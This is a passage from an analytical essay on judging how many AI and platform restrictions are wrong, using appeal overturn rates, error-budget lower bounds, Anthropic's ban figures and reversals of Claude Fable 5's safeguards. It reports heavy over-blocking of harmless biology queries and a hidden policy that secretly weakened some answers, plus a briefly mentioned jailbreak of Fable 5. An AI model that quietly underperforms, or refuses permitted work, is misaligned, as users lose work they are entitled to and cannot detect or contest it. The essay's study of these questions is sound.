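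One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, covers six platforms. It checks whether a decision followed the platform's own policies, so it would normally uphold a decision that correctly applied a bad rule. Its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* counts more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. Where its staff could examine the content, they overturned 1,714 decisions (59%) and upheld 1,193.

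| Platform | Removed content: overturned / reviewed | Content left up: overturned / reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 187 / 341 (55%) | 329 / 599 (55%) |
| Instagram | 78 / 167 (47%) | 547 / 770 (71%) |
| TikTok | 41 / 83 (49%) | 353 / 564 (63%) |
| YouTube | none listed | 121 / 227 (53%) |

The figures for removed content are all close to half, as Priest and Klein might have predicted. They don't show that half of all removals are mistakes, or that Facebook's moderators are worse than Instagram's.

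The right-hand column covers possible misses, which are posts that somebody reported and the platform left up. Three civil society organisations that campaign against hate speech brought roughly half of these reviewed disputes and won 68% of their cases. Another group submitted hundreds of racist comments posted around a single football match. The Appeals Centre had reviewed 20 of these cases and sided with the group in all of them. These groups know the rules and choose their cases, so Shavell's sorting probably works well for them. For the same reason, their success rate is a poor guide to how often platforms are wrong to leave up an ordinary reported post.

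Another 7,378 cases ended in default decisions. When a platform doesn't supply the disputed content within 30 days, the Appeals Centre may decide in the user's favour without examining the case. Counting defaults as overturns would raise the overturn share from 59% to 88%, but a default shows only that the platform failed to supply the content.

Defaults are especially common for account suspensions, which are the closest parallel to an AI company's bans. More than 5,000 suspension disputes were eligible, but the Appeals Centre received the content for fewer than 150 (under 3%). It overturned 35% of those suspensions. If platforms find it easier to locate the offending post in clear-cut cases, the rest could contain a larger share of mistakes.

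User Rights, a similar body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, but in 72.1% of those where it reviewed the substance. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, some of whom work for User Rights, also reports that platforms backed down at the outset in 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases. The rate was over half at one platform and about 2% at another. Such early corrections resemble the settlements in Priest and Klein's model. A platform that concedes its obvious mistakes early leaves the outside body with harder cases, so a smaller share of its decisions could be overturned on review than at a platform that makes fewer mistakes and concedes none.

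### How a form can triple the overturn share

The AppealMod experiment shows that the overturn share can change a lot even when the quality of the original decisions stays the same. For four months in 2022, Atreja and colleagues randomly assigned users who appealed a ban from r/pics to one of two procedures. The 438 users in the control group messaged the moderators directly, as usual. The 442 in the treatment group first had to fill in a form about their behaviour and the community's rules, which typically took about five minutes. Moderators saw an appeal from this group only after the user had completed the form.

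Moderators reviewed 438 appeals in the control group and 131 in the treatment group, where users were asked to fill out a five-minute form. They granted 48 appeals in the control group and 42 in the treatment group, a difference that could easily be chance. The form therefore nearly tripled the share of reviewed appeals that were granted, from 11% to 32%, even though the bans in the two groups should have been about equally justified because assignment was random.

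The people who gave up were not a random sample. Users whose first message was abusive completed the form 9% of the time, compared with 33% for other users. Users whose first message resembled successful past appeals were also more likely to finish. This is the sorting Shavell described, except that it works through effort instead of a fee.

It is less clear whether the form kept deserving users from appealing, because the experiment was small. The 95% confidence interval for the form's effect runs from about 5.5 fewer successful appeals per 100 appellants to 2.5 more. At the lower end, the form would have halved the number of successful appeals. Atreja and colleagues also warn that people whose first language isn't English may have found the form harder and dropped out more often.

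A successful appeal in this experiment did not always mean the ban had been a mistake. The moderators wanted to see that users had reflected on their behaviour and understood the rules, and they sometimes gave a rightly banned person a second chance. AI companies would need to record pardons separately from corrections to learn about errors from their appeals.

### What an appeal costs an AI user

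Appealing against an account ban takes fairly little effort. Someone banned by Anthropic logs in with the banned account and fills in a form, although the company warns that replies are taking longer than normal. A member of an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold can click a button to request a review. OpenAI sends a link by email and offers a separate form for people who can't open the email. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* asks appellants for their user and organisation IDs and any relevant context. In Shavell's terms, c is low, so people who were rightly banned have little reason not to appeal.

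There is less recourse against a blocked request. Users of Claude Fable 5 or 5.1 can click "Send feedback", which may help Anthropic improve its classifiers but doesn't lead to a ruling. They also may not know what went wrong. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, and Anthropic acknowledges that text the user never typed can trigger a block. Most people will presumably reword the question or accept the weaker model's answer, which is quicker than complaining but leaves no record of a mistake.

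Professionals whose work keeps triggering blocks can apply for looser safeguards, but this requires much more of them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. An individual can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access, and needs a paid plan, a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. Persona, a contractor, holds the ID and any selfie for Anthropic. By default, members must also let Anthropic retain their data to monitor for misuse. Anthropic aims to answer these applications within two days.

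Anthropic aims to review applications to Red Team Access, its programme for organisations that test systems by attacking them, within two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credential must show a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a redacted report, contract or client reference. Honest new firms may well fail to meet these requirements. Anthropic may also turn down an organisation because of the legal environment it operates in, or because its main customers are military, intelligence or law enforcement agencies. Such a refusal can follow the programme's criteria even if the applicant would have done no harm.

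OpenAI's trusted-access programme for security professionals is now called Daybreak. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) conceded that restrictions meant to prevent harm had "historically created friction for good-faith work". To join, individuals need a paid plan, a physical security key and an identity check. If they fail the identity check, support staff can't override the result or give details of the checks behind it. Applicants who don't know why they were refused can hardly judge whether the refusal was a mistake or what evidence would change it.

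In both programmes, people who want a different answer generally have to reapply. Anthropic lets refused applicants do so after seven days and recommends it particularly to those with stronger evidence. If the second application succeeds, the first refusal may have been wrong, or it may have been right on the evidence then available. OpenAI removed some individuals' access after correcting a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised but told them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. Anyone who regained access this way could be recorded as a new approval rather than an overturned decision.

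### People with no route

Some people cannot appeal. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and Anthropic's programme excludes users on its free plan. Others use Claude through another company's product. In *Cyber blocks*, a June 2026 thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a developer of security apps complained that most prompts to Claude were now blocked. Anthropic had told the developer to request access through Cursor. Cursor replied that it was still working on access and would offer it to enterprise teams first. Anthropic has since opened two of its tiers to users of other companies' platforms, but these users still depend on the platform to take part.

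People also can't use a right to appeal that they don't know about. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users about out-of-court dispute bodies, but Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, complains that platforms don't do so clearly. It received only eight eligible disputes about Pinterest in about half a year. The number could be low because Pinterest has fewer users than the other platforms, or because it doesn't tell them clearly where they can appeal.

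People can't appeal a restriction they don't know about. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it covertly limited the model's usefulness for some work on developing advanced AI models. The technical documentation disclosed the policy, but users weren't told when they got a weakened answer. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company backed down after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that visible safeguards take time to make robust because attackers can probe them, whereas a hidden one could be aimed more narrowly, letting the company release the model quickly "with very few false positives". That may have been true, but users could not have contradicted it. Their chance of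 knowing they had been restricted, the first probability in the chain, was close to zero, so there would have been almost no appeals however many of the limits were mistakes.

When a model's release is delayed, nobody has an individual decision to appeal, even if thousands of people would have benefited from an earlier release. There is also no obvious person to appeal a false negative. On social media, a stranger can see a hateful post and report it, which is how the Appeals Centre came to review more than 2,000 posts that platforms had left up. But normally only the company and the user can see a harmful request to a chatbot, and the user has no reason to complain that it got through.

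## What successful appeals can prove

Successful appeals can prove a minimum number of wrong restrictions. If an operator cancels 300 blocks and admits that they were mistakes, it made at least 300 mistakes, regardless of who appealed or why. Successful appeals are a poor basis for estimating the total, however, because too much depends on who appeals.

### A lower bound from two numbers

Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, turned this observation into a test that a company can run on its own records. The three work for Meta. They wrote about removing posts, but the logic applies to any restriction that people can appeal. Their paper is purely theoretical and does not try the test on real data.

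Let D be the number of restrictions, O the number that the operator overturned on appeal, and m the share of those overturns that were themselves mistaken, for example because a reviewer restored a post that did break the rules. The number of false positives, FP, then satisfies:

FP ≥ (1 − m) × O

Dividing by D gives a lower bound on the share of restrictions that were wrong, which is one minus precision:

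FP / D ≥ (1 − m) × O / D

Each genuine overturn identifies a different wrong restriction, so there are at least as many wrong restrictions as genuine overturns. This holds no matter who appeals. If only the most persistent tenth of wrongly restricted users appeal, the bound will be far below the true value, but it will still be correct. Rejecting justified appeals also lowers the bound without making it wrong. Only mistaken overturns could make the bound too high, and m allows for those.

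The legal scholar Sebastian Schwemer had earlier proposed estimating how many wrong decisions go unappealed. That would require a theory of who appeals, which the lower bound doesn't need. Financial auditors reason much as Agarwal and colleagues do. Once they have found more errors in a company's accounts than they will tolerate, they know the accounts fail without sampling the remaining entries.

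The bound can serve as a test if the operator commits in advance to an error budget, a maximum share of restrictions that may be wrong. In the paper's illustration, a platform with an error budget of 3% removes 1,000,000 posts and overturns 47,000 of the removals. If all the overturns were correct, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, and the platform has exceeded its budget.

Some of the overturns were probably mistaken. But a 3% error budget allows 30,000 wrong removals, so the platform could be within budget only if at least 17,000 of the 47,000 overturns, or 36.2%, were mistaken. In general, if t is the error budget, D is the number of removals, O is the number of overturns, and m is the share of overturns that were mistaken, the platform exceeded its budget if m is below 1 − t × D / O.

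Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing this break-even figure so that readers can judge whether m could be that high. Few companies would want to argue that they should have rejected more than a third of the appeals they granted. A company can measure m by having reviewers re-examine a sample of granted appeals without knowing the outcome.

The platform doesn't have to wait for every appeal either. The count of overturns can only grow, so a breach on partial data will still be a breach when the data are complete. In the illustration, the test would detect the breach once about 64% of the eventual overturns had come in. If the platform were heading for 150,000 overturns, 20% would be enough. (Agarwal and colleagues also derive a matching ceiling on recall from confirmed reports of harmful posts that stayed up.)

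### How the bound can go wrong

The counts in the inequality are easy to get wrong, because each overturn must cancel one of the D restrictions. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts in June and 10,000 in July, appeals take a month, and reviewers overturn 2% of June's removals. July's records will then contain 2,000 overturns and 10,000 removals. Dividing the two gives a "lower bound" of 20%, which could be ten times the true error rate. To avoid this, the operator has to trace each overturn back to the original decision.

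A database of restored posts may cause similar trouble if it mixes posts that users won back on appeal with posts that the company restored in bulk after withdrawing a faulty classifier. Agarwal and colleagues think that mismatched records are the most likely explanation for an apparent breach and that a company should check for them first. Finding a mismatch is still useful, because it shows that the company can't say which decisions its published precision describes.

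The reviewer also has to judge the same evidence by the same rule as the first moderator did. If a user wins by sending a document that the first moderator never saw, the first decision may have been right on the evidence available. If the company relaxed its rule between the removal and the appeal, the overturn may only reflect the change. Reviewers who restore anything doubtful are also applying a different rule, as were the r/pics moderators when they gave rightly banned users a second chance. Each wrong restriction can count only once, even if the user appealed three times.

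The company must have set the error budget before it saw the results, and the budget must apply to this group of decisions. If 3% is a long-run average or a goal, one quarter at 4.7% doesn't contradict it.

Even when all these conditions hold, the bound covers only restrictions that misapply the company's own rules, so it excludes restrictions that correctly apply a bad rule. Reviewers also share the company's rulebook and training. If moderators, reviewers and auditors all misread a rule in the same way, the test will miss the resulting mistakes.

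### Why passing the test shows so little

In the invented programme, reviewers granted 309 appeals, 9 of them by mistake. The 300 they granted correctly prove that at least 2.8% of the 10,890 blocks were wrong, but the true share is 92%.

The operator would fail the test if it had promised to keep wrong blocks below 2%, but would pass if it had promised 5%, even though its real error rate is 18 times that. The bound can't be used to rank classifiers either. Only 10% of the blocks made by the better classifier described earlier were wrong, but its 30 genuine overturns out of 1,000 blocks give it a lower bound of 3.0%, slightly higher than the original's.

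The overturns give a minimum for the false positive rate. The programme screened a million requests, so at most a million were harmless. It blocked at least 300 of those, so the rate is at least 0.03%. We already know from the refusal rate that it is at most 1.09%. An operator could find these bounds on the true rate of 1% without reviewing a random sample, but would still know almost nothing about the programme's precision.

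Sometimes the test cannot detect a breach, however bad the decisions are. If users can appeal only 2% of a platform's removals, the lower bound can never exceed 2%, so a platform with a 3% budget always passes. Agarwal and colleagues want companies to report such results as uninformative, and to decide what counts as uninformative before looking at the data.

Agarwal and colleagues tried to strengthen the test by adding an audit of randomly chosen removals. Their first version raised an alarm if the number of genuine overturns exceeded the audit's upper confidence limit on the number of wrong removals. They concluded that this alarm tests the audit and the records, and reveals almost nothing about the quality of moderation.

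Suppose that 60,000 of a million removals are wrong and a sound audit checks 1,000 at random. It would find about 60 mistakes, giving an upper 95% limit of roughly 72,000 wrong removals. Genuine overturns can't exceed 60,000, so they stay below the limit and raise no alarm. If moderation gets twice as bad, wrong removals rise to 120,000, but the audit's limit also rises to about 137,000, so there is still no alarm.

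The alarm can sound only if the audit's limit is below the true number of wrong removals, or if something is wrong with the count of overturns. A sound audit sets its limit too low at most 5% of the time, however good or bad moderation is. An alarm therefore suggests a flawed audit, mismatched records or bad luck. Bad luck becomes more likely as a platform makes more comparisons. With 20 independent categories and a 2.5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%.

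A fixed error budget avoids this problem because it doesn't rise when moderation gets worse.

### Anthropic's account bans

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many bans it overturns. The last column of the table uses these figures to give a rough lower bound on the share of bans that were wrong. It assumes that every overturned ban really was a mistake and was overturned in the same half-year it was imposed.

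| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals / bans | Overturns / appeals | Overturns / bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

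Anthropic's figures for the latest period imply that at least 0.37% of bans were wrong, because 42,000 of the 11.4 million were overturned on appeal. Applying the 10.6% overturn rate among appeals to all bans would give 1.2 million wrong ones, about 29 times as many, but that assumes the people who appealed were typical of everyone banned.

The real number could be well below 1.2 million if wrongly banned people are much more likely to appeal than others. It could also be higher. The 10.6% is a share of appeals received, and Anthropic has warned of slow replies, so some of the remaining 356,000 appeals may still have been waiting for a decision. Even if Anthropic had correctly rejected all of them, the figures alone would not be enough to rule out that 97% of the bans were wrong. We would need reasons other than the appeal figures to reject such an absurd rate.

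Between the last two half-years, bans rose almost eightfold and overturns about 25-fold. The lower bound on Anthropic's error rate tripled, but this doesn't prove that the rate itself rose, because a rate of 2% in both periods would fit the figures equally well. The jump in the share of appeals that succeeded is more suggestive. The proportion of banned users who appealed barely changed, which is weak evidence that the same sorts of people were appealing. If they were, either a larger share of the bans were wrong or reviewers became more willing to overturn them.

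Anthropic doesn't say whether the overturns it reports for a period are of bans from the same period. Adding up the four half-years reduces this problem, because then only overturns of bans made before July 2024 could be counted in the wrong period. The total is 46,200 overturns for 14.64 million bans, or 0.32%. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it counts an account twice if it bans and restores it twice.

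The reports also don't break down the bans by reason. Those on late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and the following half-year (Anthropic, 2025) mentioned only breaches of Anthropic's usage policy. The report on late 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) added breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions, so the later totals may include kinds of ban that the earlier ones left out.

A breakdown by type of account could show a much higher lower bound for some groups of bans. Suppose, for illustration, that 11 million of the latest bans removed fake accounts created in bulk, and that all 42,000 overturns came from the other 400,000 bans. The lower bound for those 400,000 would be 10.5%, compared with 0.37% for all bans.

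It is also unclear what an overturn means, because Anthropic's public help page on appeals doesn't explain what standard reviewers apply or whether they consider new evidence. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists use by people under 18 among the grounds for a ban. An adult mistaken for a minor might win an appeal by proving their age. The ban would have been factually wrong, but perhaps reasonable given the evidence Anthropic had. The bound rests on the assumption that the evidence stays the same, so such an overturn shouldn't count towards it.

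Anthropic doesn't give an error budget for bans, so its figures can't show a breach. If it had promised that no more than one ban in 1,000 would be wrong, the latest figures would show a breach unless at least 73% of the overturns were mistaken, but they would not show a breach of a promise of one in 100. They could not have shown a breach of a 5% budget, because granting every appeal would have raised the lower bound on the error rate to only 3.5%. Agarwal and colleagues accept that their test will be of little use if overturns fall far below companies' error budgets, which seems a real possibility for AI companies because so few banned users appeal.

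### The reward for rejecting appeals

A company can lower its bound by making fewer mistakes or by admitting to fewer of them. The platform in the illustration could lower its bound from 4.7% to its budget of 3% by rejecting 17,000 justified appeals. It would still have made just as many wrong removals, and 17,000 more of them would go uncorrected.

A company could get the same result less blatantly by making the appeal form longer, restricting who may appeal, or delaying reviews until the overturns miss the reporting deadline. It could also merge a category that has many mistakes with a large, accurate one. Agarwal and colleagues therefore want someone outside the company to set the test's rules in advance. They add that a fall in overturns always needs an explanation and is never an improvement in itself.

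Journalists and other outside critics could easily give Anthropic another reason to grant fewer appeals by treating its 42,000 overturns as proof that it had become 25 times more careless. Yet those users got their accounts back, and the rise in overturns may partly reflect better reviews.

A company could improve its figures by rejecting justified appeals. Outside dispute bodies offer some protection against this, because such a company should lose more often when users take their cases further, but few users do. Independent reviewers could check more directly by re-examining a random sample of rejected appeals to see how many were justified.

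### Accuracy reports without a target

The EU's reporting rules are among the most detailed anywhere, but they don't require companies to set an error budget. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) contains the templates that online services must use for their reports under the Digital Services Act. Services have to give the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation and explain how they calculated them. This is a clear improvement on the Act, which left the choice of indicators open. But all three figures describe past performance, and services don't have to set targets for them.

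The rules also let a platform choose which data it uses to calculate accuracy. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, the cheapest option is to count every decision that nobody successfully appealed as correct. The platform in their illustration would then report an accuracy of 95.3%. Its overturns prove that at least 4.7% of its removals were wrong, but they can't contradict the 95.3%, because both numbers come from the same 47,000 overturns. Rejecting more appeals would raise the reported accuracy. If a platform instead estimated precision from a random sample of removals, outsiders could check that estimate against its overturns.

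The first reports in the new format cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the reports of eight large platforms and compares them with the EU's public database, to which platforms must submit a statement of reasons for each moderation decision. The last two columns below count actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms.

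| Platform | Reported precision | Reported recall | Actions in report | Actions in database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96.0% | 52.0% | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| Instagram | 97.0% | 73.0% | 55.9 million | 53.1 million |
| LinkedIn | 98.0% | 87.0% | 4.0 million | 0.15 million |
| Pinterest | 96.0% | 93.0% | 184.3 million | 168.6 million |
| Snapchat | 94.0% | 95.0% | 19.8 million | 0.69 million |
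| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
| X | 99.8% | 98.7% | 20.9 million | none listed |
| YouTube (without ads) | 86.4% | 0.15% | 30.0 million | 0.17 million |

No platform had to commit beforehand to these impressive-looking precision figures. Plain accuracy is as misleading here as it was in the invented programme. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy with 0.15% recall, and Facebook reported 100% accuracy while catching barely half of what it should have caught.

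A more basic problem is that the lower bound depends on dividing by the right number of restrictions, and the counts differ. YouTube's report lists about 176 times as many actions as the database does, so a lower bound for YouTube could differ by a factor of 176 depending on the source. The Commission predicted in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that the common format would help people find such mismatches. It has, but nobody can apply the test to a platform's decisions until they know how many decisions there were.

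AI companies file these reports too, though the templates were designed for services that host other people's content. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai and says the templates are "not always suitable" for such a service. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* mentions safeguards against wrong outcomes but sets no error target, and the figures are in separate templates.

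Agarwal and colleagues propose that companies publish an error budget in advance, set it independently of their overturns, and report it alongside the number of decisions and overturns it applies to. An obvious objection is that companies would choose budgets too generous to exceed. Agarwal and colleagues would therefore require each company to publish its internal target and explain any change to it. They add that a generous budget would be visible in the reports, because the company would have to label more of its results uninformative. Neither safeguard is very strong, since outsiders can't easily verify an internal target and a regulator might ignore the labels.

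Separate budgets for every policy, language and country would also mean a lot of reporting, so Agarwal and colleagues would require them only where there are enough decisions for the test to be informative. A company that bans 11.4 million accounts in six months could at least set a separate budget for each of its main reasons for a ban.

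## Reversals: when the authority loosens its own restriction

An overturn corrects one decision, and only if somebody appeals. An authority can also lift or loosen a restriction on its own initiative, sometimes for millions of people at once. Because such a reversal also covers people who never appealed, it can reveal far more mistakes than overturns do. But authorities also loosen restrictions for reasons other than correcting a mistake, and outsiders often see little more than the announcement.

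### Why authorities change their minds

When an authority loosens a restriction, the restriction may have been a mistake from the start. The facts may also have changed. For example, blocking a model no longer protects anybody once a rival releases an equally capable one. The authority may have acquired a better tool, such as a classifier that can distinguish a nurse's question about poisons from one asked by someone planning to poison a person. Or it may have given in to customers, politicians or competitors while still believing the restriction was right.

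To tell these apart, reviewers need a record from the day the restriction began. It should contain the rule, the evidence, the conditions for lifting the restriction, and a sample of the original cases for reviewers to judge again.

| Reason for the reversal | What the record would show | Was the restriction wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Reviewers who see only the original evidence reject the decision | Yes |
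| Changed facts | Reviewers uphold the decision on the original evidence and reject it on the new evidence | Not at first, though it may have lasted too long |
| Better tool | No tool available at the time could have spared the harmless cases without missing more harmful ones | Many single blocks were, but using the old tool may have been right |
| Pressure | The authority's estimate of the danger has not changed, but complaints or lost sales have mounted | Unknown |

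Pressure is the hardest reason for a reversal to identify, because complaints are also evidence. If a thousand students protest about blocked homework questions, they put pressure on the company and also show it that the blocks are wrong. One sign that a company is responding only to pressure would be that it loosens the restrictions whose victims complain the most and keeps equally doubtful ones whose victims are quiet.

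Keeping the original cases also conflicts with privacy. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it told business customers that it would keep their traffic for 30 days and then delete it in almost all cases. A reviewer who wanted to re-judge a block two months later would usually find that the original traffic had been deleted.

### Fable 5 after its launch

Anthropic began selling Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer sure this was enough, partly because the new model could do some of the work of designing viruses. For the time being, most biology and chemistry requests would go to Opus 4.8 instead.

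Fewer than 5% of sessions across all subjects involved a fallback, but the rate for biologists could be much higher. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. The share of requests that led to a fallback may also be much lower than the share of sessions. If a typical session had 20 requests and each affected session had one fallback, 5% of sessions would correspond to 0.25% of requests.

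The first reversal came within two days and concerned the hidden limit on requests about developing advanced AI. Anthropic had originally estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). After the backlash, Anthropic replaced the weakened answers with visible fallbacks to Opus 4.8, and a spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff."

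Anthropic apologized for the secrecy but kept restricting the same kind of request, and the spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. Counting this reversal as the correction of a wrong restriction would therefore be misleading, because the change may have increased the number of harmless requests affected.

The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, a document about the model's safety tests, lists the passages the company rewrote on 11 June. It shows outsiders when the safeguard changed, but they have to look to the company's other statements for the reason.

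The biology safeguards took longer to loosen. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the classifier's rules with expert advice, retrained it, and cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology would now mostly get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to a weaker model, but that model was now Opus 5, which was newer than the Opus 4.8 used at launch and probably gave better answers.

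The most natural explanation for the August change is a better tool. Anthropic had said at launch that it hoped to narrow the biology safeguards as soon as possible, so the plan predated the complaints. But Anthropic was also under pressure. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that the over-blocking had become a running joke and that some sessions had stopped mid-task.

This evidence doesn't show whether the broad block was a mistake. Anthropic argues that the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months, and the new classifier arrived about eight weeks after launch. Sending biology questions to a weaker model for eight weeks seems better than giving nobody the model, if Anthropic could not have built the better classifier sooner, which outsiders cannot check. Even if the policy was right, it produced a great many false positives, as Anthropic expected.

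### What an 85% cut proves

Let k be the share of blocks that a reversal removes, and h the share of the newly released requests that are truly harmful. Then:

share of the original blocks that were wrong ≥ k × (1 − h)

If the new biology classifier releases only harmless requests, h is zero and at least 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were false positives. The share could be higher, since Anthropic accepts that some of the remaining fallbacks are also false positives. Anthropic's overturned bans give much weaker lower bounds, of fractions of a percent.

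The bound assumes that both classifiers faced the same mix of requests. If doctors who had stopped asking Fable 5 about patients came back after the update, comparing live traffic before and after would mix the effect of the new classifier with the effect of their return. The bound also counts fallbacks on harmless requests as errors, but most of the fallbacks were correct under the launch rule, which deliberately covered nearly all biology.

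The 85% reduction in blocked biology queries also gives a rough false positive rate. If the launch classifier blocked nearly every biology query, the new one still blocks about 15% of them. Since nearly all biology queries are presumably harmless, the false positive rate among them would have dropped from almost 100% to about 15%.

The August post gives no matching figure for misses. Anthropic says only that it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content (dual-use means useful for both good and harm). "Generally" could mean 99% of the time or 80%.

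This leaves much uncertain, as the invented programme shows. Suppose its operator installs a new classifier that releases 9,256 of the 10,890 blocked requests (85%) and still misses the 100 harmful requests that the old one missed.

| How the new classifier chooses | Harmful requests released | Original blocks shown to be wrong | False negative rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases only harmless requests | 0 | 9,256 (85.0%) | 10% |
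| Makes some mistakes | 45 | 9,211 (84.6%) | 14.5% |
| Releases blocks at random | 765 | 8,491 (78.0%) | 86.5% |

All three classifiers produce the same headline. The lower bound on the share of blocks that were wrong is nearly the same for all three and fairly close to the true share of 92%, because most blocked requests were harmless. For the same reason, the cut in blocks gives almost no information about misses, which range from 100 to 865.

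So we can't conclude from the 85% figure that the new classifier is better than the old one, since an operator can get the same cut by switching a classifier off most of the time. We also can't conclude that the change did more good than harm. In the table's middle row, the operator spares 9,211 harmless requests and lets through 45 more harmful ones. This does more good than harm only if one miss does less harm than about 205 wrong blocks. For biological weapons, where Anthropic says misuse could be catastrophic, it would probably do much more harm than good.

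It is also not entirely clear what fell by 85%. The August figure was for biology-related fallbacks across Anthropic's products. In September, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards fire 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Suppose that 600 of every 1,000 earlier fallbacks were on these elementary requests and the other 400 were on research. Under the September description, 510 of the 600 would disappear and all 400 might remain, so the total would fall by 51%. The lower bound on the share of biology fallbacks that were wrong would then be 51% instead of 85%, at least until someone had judged the remaining fallbacks.

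Anthropic's figures for the drop in cybersecurity interventions combine fewer errors with a change to the rule. With Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, people using the company's coding tool could expect around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic also describes this in the same announcement as 60% fewer false positives. But part of the drop came from a decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, a use that Fable 5's safeguards had deliberately blocked.

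The definition of "false positive" changed as well. In June and August, Anthropic counted the harmless requests inside its deliberate safety margin as false positives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defines them as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block", which would exclude those requests. It also explains that Anthropic widened the margin because the new model was more capable. Under the new definition, a company could deliberately block more harmless requests and still report fewer false positives.

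Many of the restrictions remain in force. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, which covers the current model, most of the company's applications still send flagged biology queries to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity queries to Opus 4.8.

### An export control that lasted 18 days

The US government lifted its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June 2026, 18 days after imposing them. Any of the four reasons could explain such a quick withdrawal, so it is not necessarily an admission of error.

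The case that the restriction was a mistake rests mainly on Anthropic's finding that weaker models could do what the jailbreak had made Fable 5 do. Some support also comes from government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, who tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the fix. According to Anthropic's summary of their view, they agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the danger was probably smaller than officials had feared.

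But the facts had also changed by 30 June, because Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. An official could therefore have lifted the controls while still believing they had been necessary on 12 June.

Bargaining may also have mattered. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited two weeks of work with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to important new models, quickly share information about serious jailbreaks, and commit staff and computing power to joint research. It had reason to settle because it was preparing to go public and, as Bove points out, investors would worry about a government that could switch off its models at will. A government that uses a restriction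 to extract concessions will lift it once it gets them, whether or not the restriction was justified.

The partial reversal of 26 June is easier to interpret. The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5 has weaker safeguards than Fable 5, so officials evidently relied on who the users were. This suggests that cutting off American cyberdefenders was a side effect the government was willing to correct.

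Officials could have made the rest of the reversal just as easy to interpret by stating on 12 June what they feared and what would end the controls. If they had feared an ability that weaker models lacked, Anthropic's comparison would have shown that the order was a mistake. If they had objected to any successful bypass, the new classifier would have met their condition, and the withdrawal would not be evidence of error.

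Withdrawing the order did not undo all of its effects, because the new classifier continued to produce extra false positives. These were unnecessary if the jailbreak exposed only routine defensive work, as Anthropic maintains.

### Mistakes that nobody has had time to correct

Mistaken restrictions take time to correct. A count of reversals in mid-July 2026 would not have included Fable 5's biology block, which Anthropic loosened three weeks later. Recent restrictions have had less time to be reversed, so dividing all reversals by all restrictions understates the share that will eventually be reversed. The understatement is largest for an authority that is imposing restrictions at a growing rate, because most of its restrictions are recent.

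Survival analysis corrects for this. Statisticians use it to study how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. They follow each case from its start, divide time into periods, and ask what share of the cases still under observation experienced the event in each period. A case that leaves the study early counts until it leaves, and they call it censored. If n₁ cases are under observation at the start of the first period and d₁ of them experience the event during it, and so on for later periods, then:

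share with the event = 1 − (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × (1 − d₃/n₃) …

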